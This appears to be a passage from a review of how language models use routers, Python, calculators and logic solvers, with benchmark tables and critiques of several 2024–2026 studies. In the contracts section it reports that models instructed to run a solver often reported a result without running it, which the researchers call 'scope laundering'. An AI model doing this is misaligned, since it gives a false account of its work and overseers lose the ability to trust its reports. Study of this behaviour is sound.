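The table gives the average loss, so lower is better. A wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, unsupported or false content adds up to 1 more, and computing adds a small amount. Jiang and colleagues repeatedly trained each router on four-fifths of the examples and scored it on the rest.

| Benchmark | Examples | Needed by the formula | Fixed action | By group | By question |
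|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS-Spam (spotting spam) | 1,114 | no positive margin | **0.0590** | **0.0590** | 0.0591 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 920 | 23 | 1.0000 | 0.9093 | **0.8970** |
| A-OKVQA (questions about pictures) | 1,145 | 45 | 0.4138 | 0.3902 | **0.3805** |
| FOLIO (logic problems) | 203 | 1,898 | 0.7520 | **0.7195** | 0.7546 |

On SMS-Spam, another action beat answering directly for only 0.9 percent of messages, so routing could not help much. FOLIO had about a ninth of the examples that the formula requires. Per-question routing did slightly worse there than always answering directly, while routing by group lowered the loss by 0.0325.

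A separate test of the outside signal used 5,000 questions about text in photographs, with the signal coming from software that reads text in images. The router that used the signal had a loss of 0.821, against 0.845 for the best of the other kinds of router. But only that router could use the signal to choose an action, so its lower loss may come from having more information rather than from a better way of routing.

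These results give some support to a separate router with a few broad categories. If arithmetic questions nearly always do better with a calculator, a few examples can show this, whereas a router that judges every question separately may need thousands. But the support is indirect, because none of the actions involved a calculator, a solver or a database. The "retrieve" action fetched no documents and only had the model list, before answering, what it could see or had read. The language models were also small (3 and 7 billion parameters).

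The FOLIO result is the most interesting and the most fragile. Jiang and colleagues deliberately gave the router only 12 features on FOLIO, against about 40 on the two image benchmarks, and richer features might have raised the margin and reduced the number of examples needed. Over 203 problems, a gain of 0.0325 is equivalent to correcting about four or five wrong answers. The gain also depended on how they formed the groups. A second group router, a small decision tree, had a loss of 0.7981 on FOLIO, worse than both the fixed action and the per-question router.

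The formula treats *α* as the share of diverted questions that the model would have got wrong, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. It breaks down on A-OKVQA, where the model got only 17 percent of the questions wrong. If the router diverted 30 percent of all questions, at most 56 percent of the diverted ones could be mistakes, which is below the break-even point of about 63 percent. A router of the kind the formula describes therefore could not have helped at that setting. The per-question router that won there could choose between all four actions and had no fixed share to divert, so its result stands, but the formula doesn't explain it.

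The margins also came from the same test data used to compare the routers, so the formula has not yet predicted the best router in advance. An automatic method that chose the kind of router by its results on the training data did well on the two image benchmarks. On FOLIO it lowered the loss by only 0.003, because it picked a per-question router in 4 of the 25 training runs. The 203 examples were too few even to choose the right kind of router reliably.

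## Arithmetic and code

The calculator in the MRKL design evaluated one expression at a time. A model that writes a program can hand over a whole calculation, including steps that repeat thousands of times. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach as the emerging consensus for calculations that must be reliable.

Using Python doesn't always raise a model's score. Models often write programs that do no real computing, and in a 2026 experiment three models did much worse on grade-school word problems with a calculator than without one.

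### Writing a program and running it

In one problem from the GSM8K set, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total. Working in text, it writes that she sold 48 / 2 = 24 in May, so 48 + 24 = 72 altogether. Working in code, it writes:

```
april = 48
may = april // 2
print(april + may)
```

Python runs the program and returns 72.

With numbers this small, the program has no advantage. The GSM-Hard benchmark replaces the small numbers in such problems with large ones. If Natalia sold 4,837,216 clips in April, only the first line of the program changes, and Python returns 7,255,824. A model working in text has to get every digit of the halving and the addition right. But if a model reads "half as many" as "twice as many", Python can't correct that mistake. For the original problem, Python would return 144 with no sign of an error.

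*Program of Thoughts Prompting* by Wenhu Chen and colleagues (2022) and *PAL: Program-Aided Language Models* by Luyu Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at about the same time. Both had the model write its reasoning as a program and used Python to do the calculation. Early work on the method reported gains of up to 13.5 percent on grade-school mathematics, according to *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* by Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026). In later systems, known as *code interpreters*, the model reads the program's output and can write another program.

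Some of the gain might come from writing code rather than running it, because writing code might help a model organise its reasoning. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the two effects separately in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, such as long arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through graphs. The models solved 17.2 percent by reasoning in text, 17.4 percent by writing a program and working out its output themselves, and 48.8 percent when Python ran the same programs.

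So nearly all of the gain came from running the code. The tasks favoured Python, because many were too long to work through in text. Even so, half of the answers were wrong when Python did the computing, so the programs must often have been faulty. The newest of the six models was Claude Haiku 4.5.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3 models on problems with many dependent steps. The researchers let the models use code for one step, then switched it off and asked for the next step. The models could still see their earlier work, but their accuracy on the next step was at most 0.4 percent.

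### Choosing between code and text

*Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) studied how well six models decide when to write code, using 14 tasks. The models, all old now, were o1-preview, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B.

With OpenAI's Code Interpreter, GPT-4o multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in Python, and got both right. It made its mistakes on the sizes in between, where it often worked in text when it should have used code. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 are weaker models, but they got every multiplication right because they switched to code as soon as the numbers grew a little.

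Telling the model to use code every time did not solve the problem either. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-4o solved on four of the tasks. The last column shows its results when it answered once in text and once in code, then combined the two answers.

| Task | Text only | Code only | Code Interpreter | Text and code, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 38 | 100 | 84 | 99 |
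| Game of 24 | 23 | 5 | 18 | 33 |
| BoxLift (robots lifting boxes) | 57 | 30 | 50 | 65 |
| Date questions | 88 | 64 | 76 | 86 |

Code can fail at the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with the basic operations to make 24. This is surprising because Python can try every possible expression in a moment. Four numbers allow at most 24 orders, 64 choices of operators and 5 ways of placing brackets, or 7,680 expressions. For the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that searched in roughly this way. GPT-4o-mini instead proposed (12 − 6) × 4 + 1 and used Python to evaluate it, which gave 25. It then tried (6 × 4) − (12 − 1), which is 13. A correct answer is 12 × (6 − 4) × 1.

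GPT-4o-mini ran code, but the code contained a guess the model had made in text. Chen and colleagues often found this, especially when they simply told a model to answer in code. Longer instructions, borrowed from a framework for building agents, raised GPT-4o's score on the Game of 24 from 5 to 88 percent. With the same instructions, it scored only 21 percent on BoxLift, where correct programs are hard to write.

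*Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) distinguishes two ways of using code. A model can reason in text and use Python for the calculations, or it can turn the whole problem into a program. The paper trains a model on both kinds of solution to each problem, then trains it to prefer the kind that a stronger model judged more suitable. A router that only chooses between "text" and "code" would not distinguish these two uses of code.

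### CodeSteer

In *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to supervise GPT-4o. The supervisor reads each of GPT-4o's answers and either accepts it or prompts GPT-4o to try again, for example with a more thorough program. A script helps the supervisor flag code with a hard-coded answer by looking for loops, searches and other signs of real computation. A second aid has GPT-4o write a program that checks its own current answer.

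To train the supervisor, the researchers scored its advice by the outcomes that followed. An exchange that ends in round *i* scores 15 − *i* if the answer is right and −*i* if it is wrong, and earlier advice gets the average score of the continuations they sampled from it. For example, if the advice to use code leads to one right and one wrong answer, both in round 2, it scores (13 − 2) / 2 = 5.5. If the advice to use text leads to two wrong answers in round 2, it scores −2, so the supervisor learns to prefer the advice to use code. The researchers left out pairs in which both scores were negative, because these would have taught the supervisor to prefer failing in fewer rounds.

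They tested it on 37 tasks involving calculation, logic, search and planning, 28 of which they had also used in training, with different questions. Each score below is a method's success rate on a task divided by the best rate any method achieved on that task, averaged over the tasks.

| System | 28 tasks used in training | 9 new tasks | All 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no guidance | 59.3 | 34.5 | 53.3 |
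| GPT-4o with Code Interpreter | 73.3 | 61.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o with a trained one-time choice of code or text | 79.7 | 72.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o with CodeSteer | 88.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| o1, reasoning in text | 83.8 | 79.4 | 82.7 |

The one-time choice is a separate router, as described in earlier sections, and it provided most of the gain. CodeSteer added 8.5 points by reacting to what GPT-4o had tried. But it scored only 77.3 without the script that inspects the code, and 75.0 without the program that checks the answer. Several rounds of advice were therefore no better than one good choice at the start unless the supervisor had both checks.

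The choice of tasks helped CodeSteer, since the researchers kept only those that were hard for GPT-4o. Its lead over o1 on new tasks was also small, and the results varied widely between tasks. CodeSteer solved every Sudoku and o1 solved none, while o1 solved every Blocksworld problem and CodeSteer solved 52 percent.

### What newer models do with Python

Newer models need much less supervision. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues gave three open models a code interpreter and tested them on the CodeSteer tasks. Qwen3-8B solved 66.5 percent of them, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B 10.3 percent.

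They then had a larger model label the habits in each answer. Qwen3-8B checked its results and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96 percent of its answers. It abandoned a failing approach and tried another in 44 percent, whereas the other two did so in under 10 percent. Because this comparison can't show that the habits caused the higher scores, the researchers rewrote training examples to contain more of them. Reinforcement learning with Python helped every model, but the rewritten examples helped only the weaker ones. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.5 percent on three sets of contest mathematics with the rewritten examples and 44.7 percent with the ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 51.8 to 74.0 percent with the ordinary examples, but only to 65.6 percent with the rewritten ones.

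Python still helps frontier models when a problem calls for a long search. *MathConstraint* (2026) tested models on 329 problems that ask for an arrangement satisfying a set of constraints. With Python, GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.9 to 80.9 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 51.7 to 72.9, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 18.5 to 70.5. Claude gained the most because it reasoned less before answering and often committed to arrangements that broke the constraints. Tools and longer reasoning can partly replace each other, so the measured value of Python depends on how long the model reasons without it.

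### An experiment in which the calculator hurt

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, report the strongest evidence against handing arithmetic to tools. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B on 500 GSM8K problems, each in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences, such as that sales vary from month to month or that someone else also sold clips.

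The experiment compared four conditions, from plain reasoning to full tool use, to find where accuracy was lost. In the first, the model reasoned in text. In the second, it had to follow the format of a tool-using system but had no tool. In the third, it could make calls, but a dummy calculator returned nothing useful. In the fourth, the calculator worked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all five versions.

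| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | Change | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 90.7 | | 85.4 | 91.4 |
| Tool-style format, no tool | 86.8 | −4.0 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| Calls that return nothing useful | 48.8 | −37.9 | 30.6 | 50.9 |
| Calls to a working calculator | 76.6 | +27.8 | 52.1 | 75.8 |

The format lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 4.0 points and the calling procedure lowered it by another 37.9, while real tool results raised it by 27.8, for a net loss of 14.1 points. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the calling procedure the "tool-use tax".

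They present this as a finding about distracting text, but the distractors can't be the cause. On the original problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2 percent without the calculator and 75.4 percent with it, a gap of 17.8 points, which is larger than the average gap. The distractors lowered the plain-reasoning score and barely changed the calculator score. Both Qwen3 models also had a larger gap on the original problems.

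The prompts are a more likely cause. The plain prompt tells the model to write out its working before giving the answer. The calculator prompt tells it to do no arithmetic in its head, and the reply format puts the final answer before the explanation. The model can still make several calls, but GPT-4.1-mini averaged only 1.3 per original problem. It seems to have put most problems into a single expression, without the written steps that normally get it above 90 percent. The most common failure, making too few successful calls to finish the calculation, fits this explanation. It occurred in half of GPT-4.1-mini's wrong answers and a larger share of Qwen3's.

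The split between −37.9 and +27.8 is also less informative than it seems. A model told not to calculate and given a broken calculator is bound to do badly, and most of that loss comes from missing results that a working calculator would supply. The net loss is the solid finding because it compares two systems that someone might use.

In one side experiment, the researchers made the calculator return the correct final answer whatever the model typed, and GPT-4.1-mini still got only 82.2 percent right. It probably often took the number for an intermediate result. For example, if a model enters 48 / 2 and gets back the final answer, 72, it may treat 72 as the number of clips Natalia sold in May, add 48, and answer 120.

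### The overlap measure and the gate

To explain why real results didn't make up for the loss, Zhang and colleagues looked at the cases where the model was right with the working calculator but wrong with the dummy. GPT-4.1-mini had 780 such cases and also solved 744 of them by plain reasoning, an *overlap* of 95.4 percent. The calculator was essential in only 36 cases out of 2,500.

The principle is sensible, since a tool adds little if it does what the model can already do. But the 95.4 percent overlap mostly reflects how easy GSM8K is. Plain reasoning solved 90.7 percent of all the problems, so it would have solved about that share of any random selection, which is only slightly below the overlap. The overlap would presumably be lower on problems with numbers as large as those in GSM-Hard.

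Their proposed remedy, G-STEP, is a gate that acts when the model is about to give its final answer. A small classifier looks at 120 features of the work so far, such as how many calls remain and which words appear in the reasoning. If it estimates at least a 5 percent chance that more work would help, the system makes the model call the calculator again. The classifier's training examples for "continue" were mainly problems that the model got wrong with the calculator and right without it.

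On new problems, the gate raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6 to 69.1 percent. A version that also made the model reason in words before the next call reached 74.9 percent, still below the 82.6 percent for plain reasoning. This further gain is another sign that the original prompt had left the model too little room to reason in words. For GPT-4.1-mini, the better version recovered less than one point of a 13-point gap.

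### Failed calls

The gate makes a model continue when it stops too soon. On harder problems, models with Python can have the opposite trouble, repeating calls that don't work. *PRUNETIR* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) counted the calls that returned an error when Qwen3-8B attempted the AIME 2024 contest. Right answers had an average of 2.0 failed calls, and wrong answers had 14.6. Hard problems would produce this pattern even if failed calls did no harm, so the researchers also tried removing the failed calls.

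Their method applies three rules while the model works:

- Once the model has fixed a faulty call, the system deletes the failed attempts from the text that the model can see.
- If two further attempts don't fix the fault, the system deletes them all and has the model write a new call from the point before the first failure.
- If that happens twice in a row, the model has to carry on without Python for a while.

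Qwen3-8B's score rose from 62.1 to 72.7 percent, and its average number of calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2. Before the change, at least one run in twenty used the maximum of 50 calls. Deleting failures after a successful fix added only 2.4 points, while starting afresh added 5.1 points and the break from Python added 3.1 points, so most of the harm came from the model getting stuck. The larger Qwen3-14B gained 4.3 points on the same contest, and both models gained less on the harder BeyondAIME problems.

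The rules rely on error messages, so they can't catch a program that runs without errors but computes the wrong thing, such as one that doubles Natalia's April sales. The study also has no comparison without Python, so it shows how to reduce the harm from bad calls but not whether using Python helped.

### Whether trained models pay the same penalty

GPT-4.1-mini and the Qwen3 models can write tool calls, but that doesn't mean they have learned to reason with a tool. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, access to Python lowered the scores of two other Qwen3 models before training and raised them afterwards. Do and colleagues found that a model trained to use a calculator became more accurate with each extra call they allowed, from zero to four.

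*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) shows how much the effect of Python varies between models. Python lowered the mathematics score of Qwen3-30B-Instruct by 4.1 points and raised that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by 4.0. Qwen3-Coder, a version built for programming, gained 10.5. Qwen3-30B-Instruct wrote 31 percent less reasoning with Python, which suggests that calls had replaced steps it needed. But Qwen3-Coder wrote 43 percent less and still gained the most, so shorter reasoning is harmful only if the code doesn't make up for the missing steps.

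How much a calculator helps also depends on the type of problem. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, with and without a calculator. On plain multiplications, the calculator fixed nearly every mistake that four of the models made and almost never spoiled a right answer. On GSM-Hard, which also requires reasoning, it corrected some answers for every model but spoiled some for most of them. For Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, it corrected 10 answers and spoiled 219.

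Calling the calculator selectively helped on GSM-Hard problems but not on plain multiplications. Google's Gemma 3 called the calculator on 94 percent of GSM-Hard problems and scored 56 percent. When a classifier that read the model's hidden state decided whether to call it, the calls fell to 29 percent and the score rose to 59 percent. On plain multiplications, the same method cut Gemma's score from 100 to 88 percent because it skipped calls the model needed. The models could write at most 512 tokens, which may have cut some of their reasoning short.

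A 14-point penalty seems unlikely for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better with tools on recent research mathematics, and GPT-5.5 did much better with Python on constraint problems. Small losses may remain, since in Wu and colleagues' tests GPT-5.5 sometimes called the calculator after reporting that it needed no help. A large penalty is most likely in a system that forces every calculation through a tool and leaves the model no room to reason between calls.

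## Logic and planning problems handed to solvers

A logic solver needs the whole problem in a formal language, including every object, every rule and the question, while a calculator needs only an expression such as 48 / 2 + 48. One wrong symbol in the translation can change the answer. Researchers who build these systems often conclude that the bottleneck is translating the problem, not choosing the solver. This conclusion fits the models of 2024 well but fits newer ones less clearly, because a strong model can often solve a problem without translating it.

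### From an English puzzle to a solver's answer

The usual system has four steps. A language model classifies the problem and then translates it into the language of a matching solver. The solver runs, and the model turns its output back into an answer such as "B". Only the solver follows fixed rules, so the model can make a mistake in any of the other three steps.

The main study of this arrangement, *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), used four kinds of solver.

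| Kind of problem | What it suits | Example | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming | Chaining simple if-then rules from known facts | Stella is a dumpus, and every dumpus is an impus. Is Stella an impus? | Pyke |
| First-order logic | Statements with "all", "some" and "no" | No animal with wings is a reptile. Is John a reptile? | Prover9 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Choosing values from a limited list so that every rule holds | Put five golfers in finishing order | MiniZinc |
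| Satisfiability modulo theories | Checking whether conditions, including arithmetic, can all hold together | Does a patient of 57 meet a clinical trial's criteria? | Z3 |

A set of conditions is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values makes all of them true. The "theories" are subjects the solver can handle, such as whole-number arithmetic. Z3 can also test whether a conclusion follows from premises by adding the opposite of the conclusion to them. If nothing satisfies the combination, the conclusion follows. The four kinds overlap. For example, Xu and colleagues send ordering puzzles to MiniZinc, while SymbolLKG sends them to Z3.

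In one of their puzzles, Rob, Ada, Dan, Joe and Mel play in a golf tournament. Ada finished above Mel, Mel finished above Dan, Joe finished below Dan, and Ada came second. Suppose the question is who came last. If `pos` is a golfer's finishing position, with 1 for the winner, the rules in MiniZinc are:

```
constraint all_different([pos[g] | g in GOLFER]);
constraint pos[Ada] < pos[Mel];
constraint pos[Mel] < pos[Dan];
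constraint pos[Joe] > pos[Dan];
constraint pos[Ada] = 2;
```

Only one order fits: Rob, Ada, Mel, Dan, Joe. So Joe came last.

### A wrong translation that runs

Suppose the model gets the fourth line backwards and writes `pos[Joe] < pos[Dan]`. This is an easy mistake because "below" suggests a smaller number, but a golfer who finishes below another has a larger position number. The program still runs, and five orders now fit the rules. Dan comes last in four of them, Rob in one and Joe in none. A system that takes the first solution will therefore give a wrong answer without reporting an error, while one that finds every solution might detect that the puzzle no longer has a single answer.

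Other mistakes are easier to catch. If the model reversed all three comparisons but still put Ada at 2, Mel would have to be 1 and Dan would need a position below 1, so the solver would report that no order exists. If the model called a function that MiniZinc doesn't have, the program would stop with an error message, which the system could pass back to the model for another try.

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) describes the usual way to measure the two kinds of failure separately, using the share of translations that run and the share of those that give the correct answer. If 90 percent run and 80 percent of those are correct, the system scores 72 percent, unless it has a fallback. Error messages help only to increase the share that run.

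A translation can also be wrong without affecting the answer. In one example by Xu and colleagues, "No animal with wings is a reptile" becomes a formula meaning that nothing with wings is a reptile. Omitting "animal" makes no difference to the question, which is about someone called John, but it would matter if the puzzle included a toy with wings.

### The systems of 2023

Several groups built systems of this kind in 2023. Logic-LM, by Liangming Pan and colleagues, used a set of solvers and corrected its translations using their error messages. SatLM, by Xi Ye and colleagues, wrote the problem as constraints for Z3. LINC, by Theo Olausson and colleagues, translated the problem into first-order logic several times and took the majority answer, which helps with occasional mistakes but not with one the model makes every time. In LLM+P, by Bo Liu and colleagues, the model described a planning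 problem in PDDL and a classical planner found the plan.

In the logic systems, a person had to choose the type of solver in advance, usually one for each dataset. SymbolLKG lists scores for Logic-LM and chain of thought that seem to be the GPT-4 results from 2023. Logic-LM, which uses a solver, was more accurate than chain of thought on FOLIO (78.9 percent against 70.6) and on ordering puzzles (87.6 percent against 75.3). It was less accurate on ProntoQA (83.2 percent against 98.8), which has the simplest rules. GPT-4 could already follow those rules almost perfectly, so translating them for a solver only added a chance of error.

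### Five datasets shuffled together

Xu and colleagues had the model choose a solver for each problem instead of assigning one in advance. They rewrote the problems from five datasets as plain text and shuffled them. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent. In the "told the type" column, GPT-4o answered without a solver but had the router's classification in its prompt.

| Dataset | Problems | GPT-4o directly | GPT-4o told the type | With the chosen solver |
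|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA (simple chains of rules) | 500 | 82.2 | 91.6 | 99.4 |
| ProofWriter (longer chains of rules) | 600 | 45.5 | 60.3 | 94.7 |
| FOLIO (first-order logic) | 204 | 63.7 | 76.0 | 69.1 |
| Logical deduction (ordering seven objects) | 700 | 67.3 | 74.4 | 95.6 |
| Clinical trials (matching patients) | 300 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 82.3 |
| All | 2,304 | 65.1 | 75.1 | 92.1 |

The router chose the intended solver 98 percent of the time. Most of the 17-point lead over GPT-4o when it was told the problem type came from two datasets, ProofWriter and logical deduction. If each dataset counted equally, the lead would be about 12 points. On FOLIO, the closest of the five datasets to ordinary English, the solver lost by 7 points, or about 14 problems.

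The clinical trials pose a different difficulty. Xu and colleagues' example trial requires informed consent and a confirmed diagnosis, but the patient's notes mention the diagnosis and not the consent. GPT-4o set consent to true, with a comment that this was assumed, and Z3 then treated the guess as a fact. The correct answers in this dataset also rest partly on experts' guesses, so no system could be expected to get all of them right.

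The solver took less than half a second, but the whole process, including the model's work, took 20 to 40 seconds per problem with GPT-4o. A direct answer took about one second.

Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o three problems at once and counted a success only if all three answers were right. The solver system succeeded 54.4 percent of the time and chain of thought 27.3 percent. They blame "reasoning drift", in which errors in one problem spoil the next. But chain of thought scored 65.1 percent on single problems, so it would be expected to get three separate problems right about 27.6 percent of the time (0.651³), almost the same as its actual score. The solver system scored 92.1 percent on single problems, which would predict 78 percent (0.921³), so combining the problems hurt it more, though it still outscored chain of thought.

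### Baselines that score too low

The gains depend on how well the models did without solvers, and some of those scores are hard to believe. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, answered 7.8 percent of the ProntoQA problems correctly without a solver, and 2.2 percent when it was told the problem type. These are true-or-false questions, so guessing would give about 50 percent.

The answers were probably in the wrong format. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with the answer under the keyword "ans", and open models also had a limit of 4,096 tokens. A reply that broke the format or ran out of space would presumably count as wrong, even if the reasoning was correct. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) reports this problem with another model, Qwen3.5-9B. Before training, it scored 14.1 percent on a set of yes-or-no puzzles, and fewer than a fifth of its replies contained an answer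 the software could read.

DeepSeek scored 73.4 percent with solvers. Its best score without a solver was 67.2 percent, when it worked through a formal translation itself. The true gain might be smaller or zero. On FOLIO, logical deduction and the clinical trials, at least one method without a solver beat the solver system.

GPT-4o's baselines may also be too low, though by less. With chain of thought, it scored 43.5 percent on ProofWriter, while the older GPT-4 results in SymbolLKG give 68.1 percent. GPT-4o scored 65.1 percent overall with and without chain of thought. The instructions asked for the answer and the reasoning in one reply, and if the answer came first, the reasoning could not have improved it.

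### Right solver, invalid translation

Small models provide the best evidence that translation is the bottleneck. The next table gives accuracy in percent over all the problems. The last column is for models that Xu and colleagues trained on about 5,000 translations written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Chose the intended solver | Best score without a solver | With solvers | With solvers, after training |
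|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0 | 75.1 | 92.1 | not trained |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99.3 | 67.2 | 73.4 | not trained |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 48.7 | 8.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.7 | 60.8 | 12.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 92.9 | 56.0 | 26.2 | 59.6 |

Qwen-2.5-7B chose solvers almost as well as GPT-4o but failed on nearly nine problems in ten, mostly because its translations weren't valid code. It got no ProntoQA, ProofWriter or FOLIO problems right. The solvers' languages are rare in training text, so a small model has seen few examples of them. Further training helped a lot, but only the version built for programming then did better with solvers than without them, and none of the three versions got above 32 percent on FOLIO. GPT-4o rarely wrote invalid code. Most of its errors came from code that ran but misstated the problem, or from misreading the solver's output.

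Choosing the right solver still matters. When Xu and colleagues assigned the four solvers at random, GPT-4o's score fell from 92.1 to 29.0 percent. A random choice is right about a quarter of the time, which would account for about 23 of the 29 points, so the wrong solver must have succeeded on only about 8 percent of the problems it was given. At those rates, the router has to choose correctly about two times in three to match GPT-4o answering directly.

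Routing wasn't the bottleneck because this test made it easy. Each dataset had its own fixed wording, such as "Does the patient match the trial?", and the classification instructions listed a "trial description" among the parts of one problem type. Xu and colleagues describe their benchmarks as relatively controlled and plan to test less obvious cases.

### Tax sums, where solvers still help

GPT-4o and the small models are old now. The best evidence on newer models is in *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026), which compares two methods on SARA, a set of short invented cases with questions about American tax law. In one method, the model read the law and answered directly. In the other, it translated only the facts of the case into Prolog, a logic-programming language, and Prolog applied handwritten rules.

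On SARA's 100 tax calculations, all 12 models did better with Prolog than when they answered directly, but on its yes-or-no questions all 12 did better answering directly, by 1 to 12 points. Most of Prolog's loss on the yes-or-no questions came from those about concepts, such as whether one person is another's dependent. On these, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92 percent directly and 80 percent with Prolog. The facts have to match the exact terms in the rules, and ordinary descriptions of a family often don't.

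The models may have seen SARA during training. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues mixed original questions with reworded copies, Gemini 3 Pro could usually pick out the original, so they made new versions with different amounts in the cases and the law. The table gives the percentage of tax calculations that each model got exactly right.

| Model | Original, directly | Original, Prolog | Changed cases and law, directly | Changed cases and law, Prolog |
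|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 82 | 15 | 80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 83 | 66 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 88 | 62 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 88 | 73 | 81 |

The solver took GPT-4o from useless to fairly good. On the original questions, it helped GPT-5.1 get about one more sum right. The solver's lead grew again on the changed questions, which Kordjamshidi and colleagues take as a sign that Prolog is more robust. It probably is, but the test favours Prolog because they calculated the new correct answers with the same Prolog rules that the solver used. If those rules disagree with the English text of the law, a model that follows the text correctly is marked wrong.

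People had also written the rules, which is the harder half of the translation. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested models that had to write the rules themselves, and let the system decline to answer when its program failed a check. GPT-5 answering directly got 76 percent right and 24 percent wrong. With rules it wrote itself, it got 53 percent right and 13 percent wrong, and declined the rest. With rules written by people, it got 50 percent right and 2 percent wrong. A tax adviser might well prefer the last system, which passes about half its cases to a person and makes few mistakes on the others.

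Rules can also be translated once, checked and used many times. Han, Takashima and Wei (2026), in *Law And Order*, had a model turn tax forms and their instructions into programs, then compared each cell with completed returns and repaired the cells that were wrong. The repaired programs were correct on all 51 held-out returns, while the best language model working alone reached 66 percent accuracy. This works because thousands of people use the same tax form, whereas a logic puzzle that someone asks once gives no chance to find the errors first.

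### Contracts, where the missing part is an assumption

Contracts rely on more unstated assumptions than tax forms do. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a statement follows from a clause in a confidentiality agreement, contradicts it, or neither. One clause lets a company use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A reader might conclude that this allows only purposes stated in the agreement. Strictly, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose, and Z3 can't assume it does unless the model writes that assumption down.

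The researchers relabelled the data by this strict standard, which should have favoured the solver. Z3 still beat direct answering for only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score rose from 63.1 to 74.5 percent. The other four models scored 6 to 23 points lower with Z3. With translations by DeepSeek-V3.2, Z3 scored 45.3 percent, below the 48 percent that always answering "neither" would score. Two trained people agreed on only 81 percent of the labels, so part of the difficulty is in the questions themselves.

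All five models did better when they classified the formal version themselves than when Z3 did it, and Claude reached 83.0 percent. The models had instructions to run the solver but often reported a result without running it, which Wang and colleagues call "scope laundering". Such an answer can be more accurate than the solver's, but it lacks a proof, and getting a proof is the main reason to use a solver.

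### Planning problems that outgrow the model

Translating a planning problem for a solver should work better than planning directly, because the problem's description grows much more slowly than the number of possible plans. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on problems with 5 to 100 blocks. When Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash planned directly, they were at most 20 percent accurate by 30 blocks. When Gemini wrote the problem in PDDL instead, it made no mistakes even at 100 blocks. An older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fell to 30 percent at 100 blocks but got everything right when it translated one sentence at a time.

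Two conditions made this easier. The models received the domain's rules in PDDL, so they had to write only the starting situation and the goal. The planning software also ran out of time on the larger problems, so the researchers counted a translation as a success if it matched a reference file. The 100 percent therefore means that Gemini stated the problems correctly, not that a plan was found. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro solved some much larger block problems without a planner, so the collapse at 30 blocks may partly reflect the use of smaller models.

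Translating a problem into a solver's language can take much more text as the problem grows. Jiang, Huang and colleagues give the example of a sentence that describes 10,000 blocks and puts every even-numbered one in a single stack. The same description takes tens of thousands of lines in PDDL. They had the models write a Python program that generates the PDDL file, so the amount of text the models write hardly grows with the problem. This did better than writing the file directly in nearly every domain, and on some large problems the direct method used up to nearly four times as many reasoning tokens.

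Other results are less favourable to translation. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), two simple methods of planning directly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat every translation method except the paper's own, although the ranking changed with other models. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) found that models did worse on scheduling and similar problems when they wrote programs than when they solved the problems directly. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the programs were also less than half as accurate on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest.

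### Models that solve the problem before translating it

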